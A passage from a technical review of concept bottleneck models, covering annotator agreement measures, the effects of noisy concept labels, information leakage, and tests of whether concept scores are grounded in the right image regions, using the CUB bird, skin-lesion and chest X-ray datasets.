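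Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance differently from kappa. It uses the same formula but sets p_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of images that the two annotators mark. For the blue-white veil, this makes p_e 0.147 and AC1 0.91, while kappa for the same table is 0.46. Wei and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.63 for enlarged lymph nodes, which appeared in 1.3% of their X-rays. The 95% interval for that kappa was wide, from 0.45 to 0.78, because so few X-rays showed the finding.

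AC1 is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often two radiologists agree. An auditor testing a rule such as "veil → melanoma" should probably pay more attention to kappa, because the rule applies only to lesions where somebody saw a veil. Publishing the four counts is better still, because readers can calculate either measure from them.

### Comparing kappas across datasets

A radiologist checked the ROCOv2 labels by independently relabelling about 400 images for each type of label, following the same guidelines as the annotators. The table shows the results alongside the estimate for SkinCon.

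| Labels | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCOv2, type of scan | 94.5% | 23.5% | 0.93 |
| ROCOv2, body region | 90.8% | 19.1% | 0.89 |
| ROCOv2, direction of the beam | 66.2% | 23.6% | 0.56 |
| SkinCon, if every box counts | 94% | about 88% | about 0.49 |

Annotators agreed less often on body regions than on SkinCon's concepts, yet the kappa for body regions is far higher because kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance. An X-ray can show any of eight regions, and none dominates, so two people choosing at random would seldom agree.

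REVEAL-CXR's kappas look high for such difficult material partly because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with a majority of three that included the radiologist's own vote. Kappa was above 0.7 for nine of the 12 findings, and the highest was 0.81 for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. To see how much the own vote matters, suppose that three radiologists read 100 X-rays, half of which show a finding, and split two to one on 30 of them. On average, a radiologist matches the majority on 90% of the X-rays, but two radiologists match each other on only 80%. Kappa is then about 0.8 against the majority and 0.6 between radiologists. The REVEAL-CXR figures are therefore not comparable with those for ROCOv2, where the radiologist had no part in the original labels.

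All three radiologists also started with the same suggested list of findings. If a radiologist chose "agree all", Wei and colleagues kept the suggestions as that radiologist's list. Otherwise, they had a language model revise the suggestions according to the radiologist's comment. Many radiologists who disagreed left no comment, so only 681 X-rays ended up with a majority list.

Even with these advantages, the kappa for airspace opacity was just 0.48. Rarity can't explain the low agreement, because airspace opacity was the most common finding, present in about 85% of the X-rays. Earlier studies had also found poor agreement on it.

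### Error, ambiguity and differences in definition

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the image is ambiguous, or because they use the same word differently. You can't tell from a kappa of 0.5 which of these happened, and they need different remedies.

Mistakes are the easiest to deal with. If three annotators each get 10% of the labels wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But expert review doesn't remove every mistake. Moll and colleagues later examined 115 cases in which an AI system's answers differed from the experts' settled ones. A senior haematologist judged that the system was right and the experts wrong in 11 of them, and that both answers were defensible in another 39.

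Ambiguity is different because more annotators, or more careful ones, wouldn't remove it. Dermatologists agree that a flat lesion under 1 cm across is a macule and a larger one is a patch, but as Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge, judging size from a photograph is subjective. Similarly, Rückert and colleagues note that even experienced professionals find it hard to tell whether an X-ray beam passed from front to back or from back to front without further context, which many captions don't provide. A majority vote on such an image produces a definite label without adding evidence, so it would be more accurate to record that annotators were split.

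Some of the disagreement about body regions came from the categories. Arthritis of the hip can affect both the socket, which belongs to the pelvis, and the head of the thigh bone, which belongs to the leg. Annotators had to choose one region, so two people who saw the same thing could label it differently. Rückert and colleagues plan to solve this by allowing several labels per image.

Something similar may have happened with airspace opacity. Wei and colleagues define it as an effect of the lung's air sacs filling with fluid, pus, blood or cells. But the instructions for the language model that proposed the labels also listed atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, as an example. A radiologist who followed the definition could reject the label on an X-ray where a colleague who used the term more broadly would accept it. Voting in such a case only selects the more popular definition.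 Someone testing an expert's rule needs the definition the expert had in mind, even if most annotators use another.

To find out why annotators disagree, someone can classify their disagreements, as the haematologist in the myeloma project did. Of the 143 disagreements that remained in the final set, 39.2% were between equivalent answers, 36.4% made no clinical difference and 8.4% were clinically significant. Agreement also depended on the kind of question. Kappa was 0.69 for questions that needed only one record, 0.60 for those that combined several sources over time, and 0.57 for those that applied medical criteria across many documents. Image concepts might show the same pattern, with better agreement on "black" than on "atypical network".

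The classification is itself a human judgment. When another oncologist independently reclassified 46 of the 115 cases involving the AI system, agreement (kappa) was 0.67 for the six detailed categories and 0.80 for three broader severity levels.

### What random errors do to a model

The effect of real annotators' errors is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the right labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) instead simulated errors in the CUB birds and AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. Before training, they flipped each concept label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. They then trained CBMs, fitting the concept predictor and a linear label predictor independently, and averaged the results over three runs.

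| Labels flipped | CUB, concept accuracy | CUB, label accuracy | AwA2, concept accuracy | AwA2, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

The model identified only one bird in 25, even though its concept accuracy was 85.4%. Most of the concepts are uncommon, so a concept predictor can be right most of the time by predicting "absent", but those predictions don't help to tell 200 species apart. Accuracy in identifying the animals fell much less until the noise reached 40%, perhaps because 50 kinds of animal are easier to distinguish than 200 kinds of bird.

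Randomly flipping labels especially harms rare concepts. Suppose ten birds in 100 have red wings. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves six of those ten labelled "red" and adds the label to 36 of the other 90, so only six of the 42 "red" labels are right. Park and colleagues observed the same effect in their data, where rare and common concepts became almost equally frequent at the highest noise level.

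A dermatologist is unlikely to see a blue-white veil on 40% of the moles that have none, and even a 10% error rate is high by human standards. Two annotators who each flipped 10% of their labels at random would agree on 82% of the labels, and for concepts as rare as SkinCon's, their kappa would be about 0.29. But human errors probably cluster on difficult images and similar concepts, which could do more harm than the same number of scattered errors. Park and colleagues tested some less uniform noise, including errors confined to related concepts such as wing colours. The results were broadly similar, with slightly lower concept accuracy when the noise was heavy.

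Park and colleagues also changed some birds' species labels at random while leaving the concept labels alone. This did little harm, while wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong concept and species labels together. They think that a linear label predictor is too simple to fit the wrong species labels. The result suggests checking concept labels first when the budget for checking is limited.

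The training method affects whether wrong concept labels do more harm to a model's concept predictions or to its final predictions. With 40% of the concept labels flipped, a jointly trained model still identified 50.1% of the birds, compared with 4.0% for the independently trained one. But its concept accuracy was 57.3% instead of 85.4%, so leakage probably accounts for much of its accuracy in identifying birds.

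### How wrong labels affect an audit

Wrong concept labels can also make a model depart from an expert's rule. Park and colleagues compared the label predictor's weights for one species, Le Conte's sparrow, at different levels of label noise. With clean labels, the five largest weights belonged to sensible features such as a grey back. Their order was much the same with 20% noise. At 40%, the grey back had almost no weight and irrelevant concepts had large ones. An ornithologist reading those weights would correctly conclude that the model had learned a bad rule for this sparrow, but the cause would be the training labels rather than the birds or the method.

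Noise in the training labels also makes interventions less useful. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its correct value, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds. The models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise identified 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. With every concept correct, the remaining errors must come from the label predictor, so the model trained with 40% noise had learned a poor rule as well as poor concepts. Even after these corrections, it did worse than the clean model did without any. The models trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to mistakes by the person intervening.

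### The few concepts that cause most of the loss

Park and colleagues flipped all concept labels at the same rate, but accuracy fell far more on some concepts than on others. They call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all 112 concepts. About 23% were susceptible. With 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

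Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible concepts may have more ambiguous meanings. Other causes are possible, because the added errors were random and unrelated to how hard a concept was to see. An accuracy of 39.6% on yes-or-no concepts is worse than chance, so the predictor must have repeated the same kind of mistake. It may have predicted "absent" for nearly every concept. It would then be right about the many features a species lacks and wrong about the few it has, which are the ones that identify it. If so, accuracy on present concepts alone would reveal the problem sooner than overall accuracy.

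The proposed remedy has two stages. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, which changes how the model trains. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss. This method looks for weights whose loss remains low after the worst possible small change ε:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of loss(w + ε)

The size of the allowed change is ρ. A model trained this way is less sensitive to small disturbances and, according to earlier research, to wrong labels. On the birds, training this way raised label accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 points with 20% noise and 1.0 point with 40%. It therefore seems to improve the model in general rather than undo the effect of the noise.

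The second stage takes place when the model is in use. A person corrects the concepts about which the model is least certain, as measured by the entropy of each score ĉ:

H(ĉ) = −ĉ log ĉ − (1 − ĉ) log(1 − ĉ)

Uncertainty is highest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Correcting the susceptible concepts directly would work well, but identifying them requires a model trained on clean labels, which a developer with noisy data doesn't have. The developer can use uncertainty instead. Among the susceptible concepts, the more uncertain ones tended to have lost more accuracy.

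With 20% noise and ordinary training, correcting five random concepts per bird raised label accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%. Correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised it to 71.2%, close to the clean model's 74.3%. Correcting the ten most uncertain concepts and using sharpness-aware training raised it to 85.1%. With 40% noise, the same combination reached 12.4%.

These figures assume that somebody supplies ten correct values for every new photograph. A birdwatcher might do that for one puzzling bird, but a clinic could hardly do it for every mole. The method also misses concepts that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence, and repeated human errors are likely to cause such predictions. If every annotator mistakes pen marks for a veil, the model will confidently make the same mistake.

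### Treating labels as preferences

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that concept labels can be wrong even when annotators make no mistakes. Developers often crop training images at random, which can remove the beak from a photograph still labeled "red beak". Some photographs in CUB and AwA2 don't match their concept labels even before cropping, because the labels describe the class and not the individual image. So even the "none" row in Park and colleagues' results includes some wrong labels.

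The solution that Penaloza and colleagues propose, concept preference optimization, changes the part of the training loss that deals with concepts. Ordinary training treats every concept label as correct. Their method assumes only that the label in the dataset is better than the model's own guess, which is a safe assumption early in training, when the guesses are poor. For each image x, the model draws a guess c′ at random according to its current probabilities p, and the loss compares this guess with the dataset's label c:

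loss = −log σ( log[p(c|x) / p₀(c|x)] − log[p(c′|x) / p₀(c′|x)] )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and p₀ is a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before training. If the prior treats all values as equally likely, it cancels out. When the guess matches the label, the two terms are equal and the model learns nothing from that label. When the guess and label differ, the loss for a single concept is the usual −log p(c|x).

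Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the dataset's label. Ordinary training pushes the model towards the label with a strength of 1 − p. The guess differs from the label with probability 1 − p, so the average strength under the new loss is (1 − p)².

| Probability the model gives to the dataset's label | Push in ordinary training | Push under the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
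| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The pushes are always smaller, and Penaloza and colleagues argue that this makes the model less sensitive to noise. The table suggests that the protection is partial, because a wrong label that contradicts a confident model still pushes almost as hard as before. The pushes shrink most when the model already leans towards the label, so the new loss mainly keeps the model from becoming certain, whether the label is right or wrong. That should help against memorising mistakes, but it is less clear that it helps the model reject them.

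Experiments provide better evidence. Penaloza and colleagues report that wrong concept labels reduced performance by as much as 25%, and that their loss function consistently beat the ordinary one on three real-world datasets, both with the original labels and after they added noise. The added noise was simulated, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. The comparison on the original labels is perhaps more relevant to practice, because any mistakes in those labels came from people, the way the dataset was built, or the cropping.

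### Annotators who can say how sure they are

Another approach is to let annotators express their doubts. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, focusing mainly on interventions, which most earlier research had tested with a simulated expert who was always certain and always right. They built two datasets. UMNIST is based on handwritten digits and has simulated uncertainty, in amounts the researchers could control. For CUB-S, people relabelled CUB images with soft labels, which record how likely they thought each concept was.

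A soft label is easy to put into a model. In the melanoma example, a dermatologist who is 70% sure of a blue-white veil could set its score to 0.7. With the checklist's weights, the total would rise from 2.8 to 4.0, compared with 4.6 if she were certain. A concept embedding model would mix its two vectors in a ratio of 70 to 30. But a label predictor trained only on zeros and ones has never received a 0.7, and if it isn't linear, it may respond erratically. Collins and colleagues found that existing concept-based models had weaknesses in handling uncertain interventions, and that training on uncertain labels may reduce these weaknesses.

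Soft labels are most useful when an image is ambiguous. An annotator who can't judge the size of a lesion can say so, and the model can learn that such photographs are unclear. Soft labels help little when annotators define a concept differently, because someone who counts a collapsed lung as airspace opacity may be completely sure of it.

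## Does a learned concept mean what annotators mean by it?

A concept predictor can match every annotator's label and still give scores that mean something else. Suppose a melanoma model gives the blue-white veil a score of 0.97 on malignant lesions and 0.91 on benign lesions that also have a veil. Both scores round to "present", so its concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor can use the gap between the scores to separate the two groups, a problem called leakage, and a user who reads only "veil: present" can't see the gap. A score can also lack grounding, like the veil score that responded to blue ink. Comparing scores with annotators' labels detects neither problem, even when the annotators agree.

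### Information hidden in the scores

Researchers noticed leakage soon after CBMs became popular. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts two findings from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that a predictor with high concept accuracy may rely on more than the features that belong to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Mahinpei's group found this even in sequential training, where g never learns from the final labels. This can happen because g's scores depend on the whole image. If g scores a veil slightly lower when the lesion has a regular border, and such lesions are usually benign, f can learn to use the lower score as a sign that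 the lesion is benign.

Rounding the scores to yes-or-no values reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard CBMs, which Havasi and colleagues introduced in 2022, as predicting the label from such values only.

A common way to measure leakage uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. A concept score ĉ_j leaks information about the label if

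I(ĉ_j; y) > I(c_j; y)

where c_j is the true concept value. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess for several designs. It was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and only 0.002 for a variant called ECBM. The ECBM did so well because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A leakage score near zero is therefore reassuring only if the label predictor actually uses the concept scores.

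A positive excess isn't always a fault, either. Annotators mark a veil as present or absent, but veils vary in extent and colour. If denser veils are more often malignant, a score that tracks density will carry more information about the diagnosis than the annotators' labels do. A dermatologist would probably accept such a score.

### Labels for a species and labels for a photograph

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in models trained on the CUB bird dataset. They started with the labels, which exist in two versions.

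Each photograph in the original dataset has image-level labels for 312 attributes from a single online worker, who also recorded how certain each judgment was and whether the attribute was visible. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to all of its photographs. They also dropped attributes present in too few species, which left 112. Most later work uses these class-level labels. Voting removes many random mistakes, but the resulting label describes the species rather than the individual photograph. If most photographs of a species show a male with a red wing, a brown female is also labeled "red wing", and so is a bird whose wings are behind a branch.

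The workers' judgments and the class-level labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so they disagree on about 20 of the 112 concepts in a typical photograph. Keeping only the judgments that workers were certain about raised agreement to just 84%, so uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent.

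This changes what a high concept accuracy means. A predictor that predicted exactly what the workers saw would score 82% against the class-level labels. The CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels both scored about 95%, which they could only do by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. The same models scored 81% against the image-level labels, about what someone would score by identifying every species correctly and copying out its class-level labels.

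Copying is possible because each species has its own combination of class-level labels, so the full set of 112 labels identifies the species. This almost certainly explains why Park and colleagues' model identified 99.8% of the birds once they had replaced every predicted concept with its "correct" class-level label.

Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on the image-level concept labels, without the photographs. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds. Published CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%, which at first sight suggests that about half of their accuracy comes from something other than the concepts.

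That conclusion would be premature, because one worker's ticks are a noisy record of what a photograph shows, and a predictor trained on thousands of photographs can average out much of the noise. Its scores can also express degrees, such as a wing being somewhat red. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference band, not a ceiling. An accuracy of 70% is a reason to look for other sources of information, which they then did.

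### How much of the accuracy passes through the scores

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions depend on more than its concept scores by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on part of another model's output. Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model, collected its 112 scores for every photograph, and trained a logistic regression to predict the species from them. They repeated this with the scores rounded to yes or no. For the CEM, they also trained a probe on the concept vectors.

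| Model and its training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The CEM trained on image-level labels shows the most leakage. Its yes-or-no concepts alone give an accuracy of 38.8%, about the same as the workers' own labels. The exact values of the scores add 13 points, and information outside the scores adds another 15. The probe on the vectors recovers all of the model's accuracy, so that information is evidently in the vectors, where a user who inspects the scores can't see it.

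With class-level labels, the gap between the CEM's own accuracy and that of the probe on its scores is only seven points. The ordinary CBM also has a gap of almost four points, although its label predictor receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the CBM's gap arises partly because its label predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was trained afterwards. A gap of almost four points can therefore appear without a hidden path, which weakens the CEM's seven points as evidence of one. The CEM's gap of 15 points, against one for the CBM, is much more convincing.

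Rounding hardly matters in the class-level rows, which suggests that hard CBMs do little to prevent leakage on this dataset. A hard CBM keeps f from using the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to identify one of 200 species. If g first recognises the species and then outputs that species' usual concepts, label information still reaches f even when every answer is "yes" or "no".

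### Restricting each score to a small patch

The next step was to find out how species information gets into the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suspected four features of the usual design, and the most important turned out to be that each score can depend on the entire photograph. They replaced the usual image encoder with BagNet, a network in which each output depends only on a small square of the image. A concept's score is then its best match anywhere in the picture:

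score_j(x) = max over positions of cos(z_j, p_j)

Here z_j is a vector computed from one patch, and p_j is a vector the model learns for the concept. These models were trained only on class-level concept labels, and a probe then measured how well the frozen scores identify the species.

| Area that one score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
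| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the 33-pixel patch covered about 2% of the area. Restricting each score to such a patch cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%, not far from the 37.5% that the image-level labels support.

Some of this loss may be legitimate, because a patch of 33 pixels can't contain a bird's whole outline or the pattern of an entire wing. The model therefore loses real evidence for some concepts along with the irrelevant context. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the encoder may also have changed more than the patch size. The match with the reference is also less close than it sounds, because the same design trained on image-level labels supported a species accuracy of only 25%. The table shows that a large part of the species information comes from outside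 the patch, but not how much of that part is improper.

Joint training gives a clearer result. When the 33-pixel model was also trained on species labels, its concept scores predicted the species more accurately (55%, up from 43%) but the concepts less accurately (70.6%, down from 90.4%).

The length of the internal vectors is another route. An ordinary CBM computes each concept score from one shared vector z and a weight vector w_j:

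score_j = |w_j| · |z| · cos(angle between them)

The angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but a longer z makes every positive score larger. In one CBM, the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The lengths evidently carried information about the species that concept accuracy doesn't measure, although confining all scores to a narrow range may also have made the label predictor harder to train.

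They had also suspected that letting all concepts share one internal representation would help species information spread. The experiment didn't confirm this, as sharing lowered both the concept accuracy and the species accuracy of the scores.

The 33-pixel model's concept accuracy of 90.4% in the table should still concern an auditor, because a model that predicted only what the workers saw would reach just 82%. Even though each of its scores depends on only 2% of the picture, the 33-pixel model must be inferring some concepts from something else.

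### Where the evidence for a score comes from

One can test grounding directly by checking which part of the image determines a concept's score. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned this into a benchmark in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, using CUB, which marks the position of 15 body parts in each photograph. For every concept present in a photograph, they compute a heat map of the pixels that influenced the score, draw a box of fixed size around its hottest point, and check whether the box contains the right body part. The benchmark result, from 0 to 1, is averaged over images and then over concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard CBMs fail this test. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the usual step of averaging features over the whole image before predicting concepts, and they improved the results considerably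 by predicting concepts from separate parts of the image.

Heat maps only approximate what a network depends on. This is easier to determine with BagNet because every score comes from one identifiable patch. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They included only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted by the model.

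| Body part the concept describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicted the colours of bodies, wings and tails mainly from the head, and this accounted for the extra concept accuracy. The head is the most distinctive part of most birds in the dataset, and every photograph of a species has the same labels. A patch that identifies the species therefore predicts the tail label as well as the tail does, or better, since the tail is often out of sight. Training does not discourage this, and the prediction counts as correct.

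Image-level labels weaken the shortcut because they vary within a species. If the worker saw a black tail in one photograph and no tail in the next, the model can't use the head to tell the two labels apart. With image-level labels, the evidence for body concepts moved towards the body, but the evidence for tail and leg concepts hardly improved. A stricter test compared concepts that share a description, such as a brown wing and a brown back, and measured how often the evidence was closer to the right part than to the other one. It was closer in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, where guessing gives 50%, so a model trained on image-level labels can still confuse one brown part with another.

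An ornithologist who wants to test a rule about tails with the class-level model would mostly be testing a rule about heads.

### Removing the evidence

A simpler test, which works for any model, is to cover up the evidence for a concept. If the concept's score depends on that evidence, it should drop. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM predicted a grey forehead with a probability of 86.4%. When they removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

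Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this systematically by blacking out either the part of the image that a concept describes or an unrelated part, then measuring the average change in the concept's score. They used the bird images and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset and model | Change when the right part is covered | Change when an unrelated part is covered |
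|---|---|---|
| Birds, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. On the birds, covering the right part made almost no more difference than covering a wrong one. On COCO, the ordinary CBM did somewhat better, perhaps because a COCO label records whether the object is in that photograph.

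Researchers disagree about how to read the rows for CEM and ProbCBM. Raman and colleagues regard these models as promising, partly because irrelevant changes affect them less. Saralajew and colleagues take the same bird results as a sign that the scores are insensitive even to the region they describe. Saralajew and colleagues' reading seems right for the birds. A broken detector that always output 0.5 would have zeros in both columns, so a small number in the right column is good only if the number in the left column is large.

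Raman and colleagues also tested whether correlated concepts are the cause, using artificial images of triangles and squares whose shapes were independent of one another. A seven-layer predictor had perfect concept accuracy, but they could push its score from one extreme to the other by searching for the most damaging pixels outside the relevant shape. This test is very demanding, since such pixels wouldn't appear in a real photograph, but it shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee grounding even when there is no misleading correlation to learn.

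Where concepts are correlated, a predictor can do well without looking at the right part at all. Raman and colleagues give a bound for this. Suppose that s other concepts each predict the one in question with an error of at most α, and that each occurs in at least a share β of the images. A predictor that uses only those other concepts can then have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

If the s cues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them is present. With ten cues, each present in 30% of images and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, so a "tail colour" score could be right 92% of the time on birds without tails. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores depend less on the rest of the image, in both the artificial images and the photographs.

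Saralajew and colleagues ran a version of the test with a blur instead of a black patch on the CEM and the 33-pixel model, both trained on class-level labels. The table shows how far the scores fell. The figures for unrelated and random areas were calculated from the differences they report.

| What they blurred | 33-pixel model, scores from −1 to 1 | CEM, scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The part that the concept describes | 0.437 | 0.034 |
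| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Species predictions that changed after blurring the right part | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the first model is 13 times as sensitive as the CEM. The first model's scores are cosines, which span a range twice as wide as the CEM's probabilities. Halving the cosines isn't enough to make the columns comparable, because a probability near 1 hardly changes even when the evidence behind it weakens a lot. If the logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability only drops from 0.998 to 0.982. The models also differed in their encoders, in how the photographs were cropped, and in which concepts they predicted well enough for the test.

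Comparisons within a column avoid most of these problems. For the CEM, blurring an unrelated part had about nine tenths of the effect of blurring the right one. For the 33-pixel model, it had about two thirds, a modest improvement. Concepts about the head again strongly affect the average. Blurring the right part lowered this model's scores by 0.755 for those concepts, but by only 0.135 for the others.

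The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the CEM's explanations. Blurring one part of the bird changed the predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, while the score of the concept describing that part barely moved. Comparing the concept scores before and after blurring would therefore do little to explain the new prediction.

Saralajew and colleagues' results suggest how interventions could go wrong, though they didn't test any. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, f has learned to use it as evidence of the species. When a birdwatcher looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value describes the beak, but f still uses it as it used the old one.

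### Exchanging parts between models

If two models use "wing is red" in the same sense, the concept predictor of one should work with the label predictor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) based a test on this idea in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five CBMs from different random starting points, combined each model's concept predictor with the label predictors of the other four, and measured how much accuracy the 20 mismatched pairs lost.

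They first tried it on artificial pictures of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes. They trained all models jointly and varied λ, the weight of the concept errors in the training loss.

| λ | Accuracy with the model's own f | Accuracy with another model's f | Agreement with the true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

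Guessing would give 20% in the middle column and about 50% in the right column. With a small λ, each model had learned its own code, in which "red" might stand for anything, and its own f had learned to decode it. The usual accuracy figure does not show whether this has happened.

As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one g together with five label predictors and hid a random fifth of the concepts from each predictor. A private code is harder to maintain when it has to work for five predictors that are missing different concepts. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after an exchange from 26% to 49%, or to 51% with an added penalty for relying on unreliable concepts. The remedy was only partial, whereas raising λ to 1 solved the problem completely.

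On the birds, with λ = 1, exchanging parts caused only a small drop, from 70.7% to 70.2%. None of the 112 concepts fell below the researchers' reliability threshold, and they conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

This result doesn't contradict the audit, because the two tests detect different faults. An exchange can reveal codes that are private to one model, but not a mistake that all the models share. If all five concept predictors infer tail colour from the head, they will produce much the same scores and be interchangeable. The choice of labels makes such a shared mistake likely. Given the true concept labels, the label predictors identified at least 98% of the birds, which would be impossible with image-level labels, since those support only about 37.5%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez must therefore have used class-level labels, so their reliability scores show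 that the models agree with what is typical of each species.

Comparing several models is still useful for single photographs. In a picture of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five concept predictors agreed that the plumage was black. But for grey legs they gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The researchers measure such disagreement by taking the entropy H of the average probability and subtracting the average entropy of the individual ones:

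H(0.52) − average of H(0.02), H(0.59), H(0.97), H(0.03), H(0.99) = 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47

The result would be zero if all five gave the same answer, even an unsure 0.5. Here four of the five are nearly certain but contradict each other, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Across the test set, predictions with more disagreement of this kind were more often wrong. An auditor can use a high value to decide which concept to check by eye. A low value is not very informative, for the same reason that a successful exchange isn't.

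### When extra information helps

Most of the literature treats leakage as a defect to eliminate. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-developed the CEM, argues that this is often the wrong goal, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. If nobody thought to include "scales" as a concept, a leak-free model will be bad at recognising reptiles. Its explanations will also be incomplete, because its concepts leave out what makes an animal a reptile.

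He illustrates this by keeping only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which also has a side channel of 500 unnamed values computed from the image, identified 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the 22 named concepts about as well as the CBM, with a mean AUC of 0.937 against 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. He states them by first dividing what the model passes to f into a part that represents the concepts and a remainder R.

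- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). Once the true concepts are known, the remainder contains everything else that the image reveals about the label.
- Localization: the information that a concept adds about the label is in the part that an intervention changes, so that correcting the concept has the proper effect. Here "localization" refers to a place in the model's internal representation and has nothing to do with places in the image.

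The conditions do not always hold. With 22 concepts, some leaky models hardly improved, or got worse, when a person corrected their concepts. These included hybrids with many unnamed values and CEMs trained without random interventions. Their label predictors had learned to rely on the extra information, so they made little use of the named concepts.

The remedy is an additional term in the training loss, namely the label error after all concepts have been set to their true values:

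L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y)

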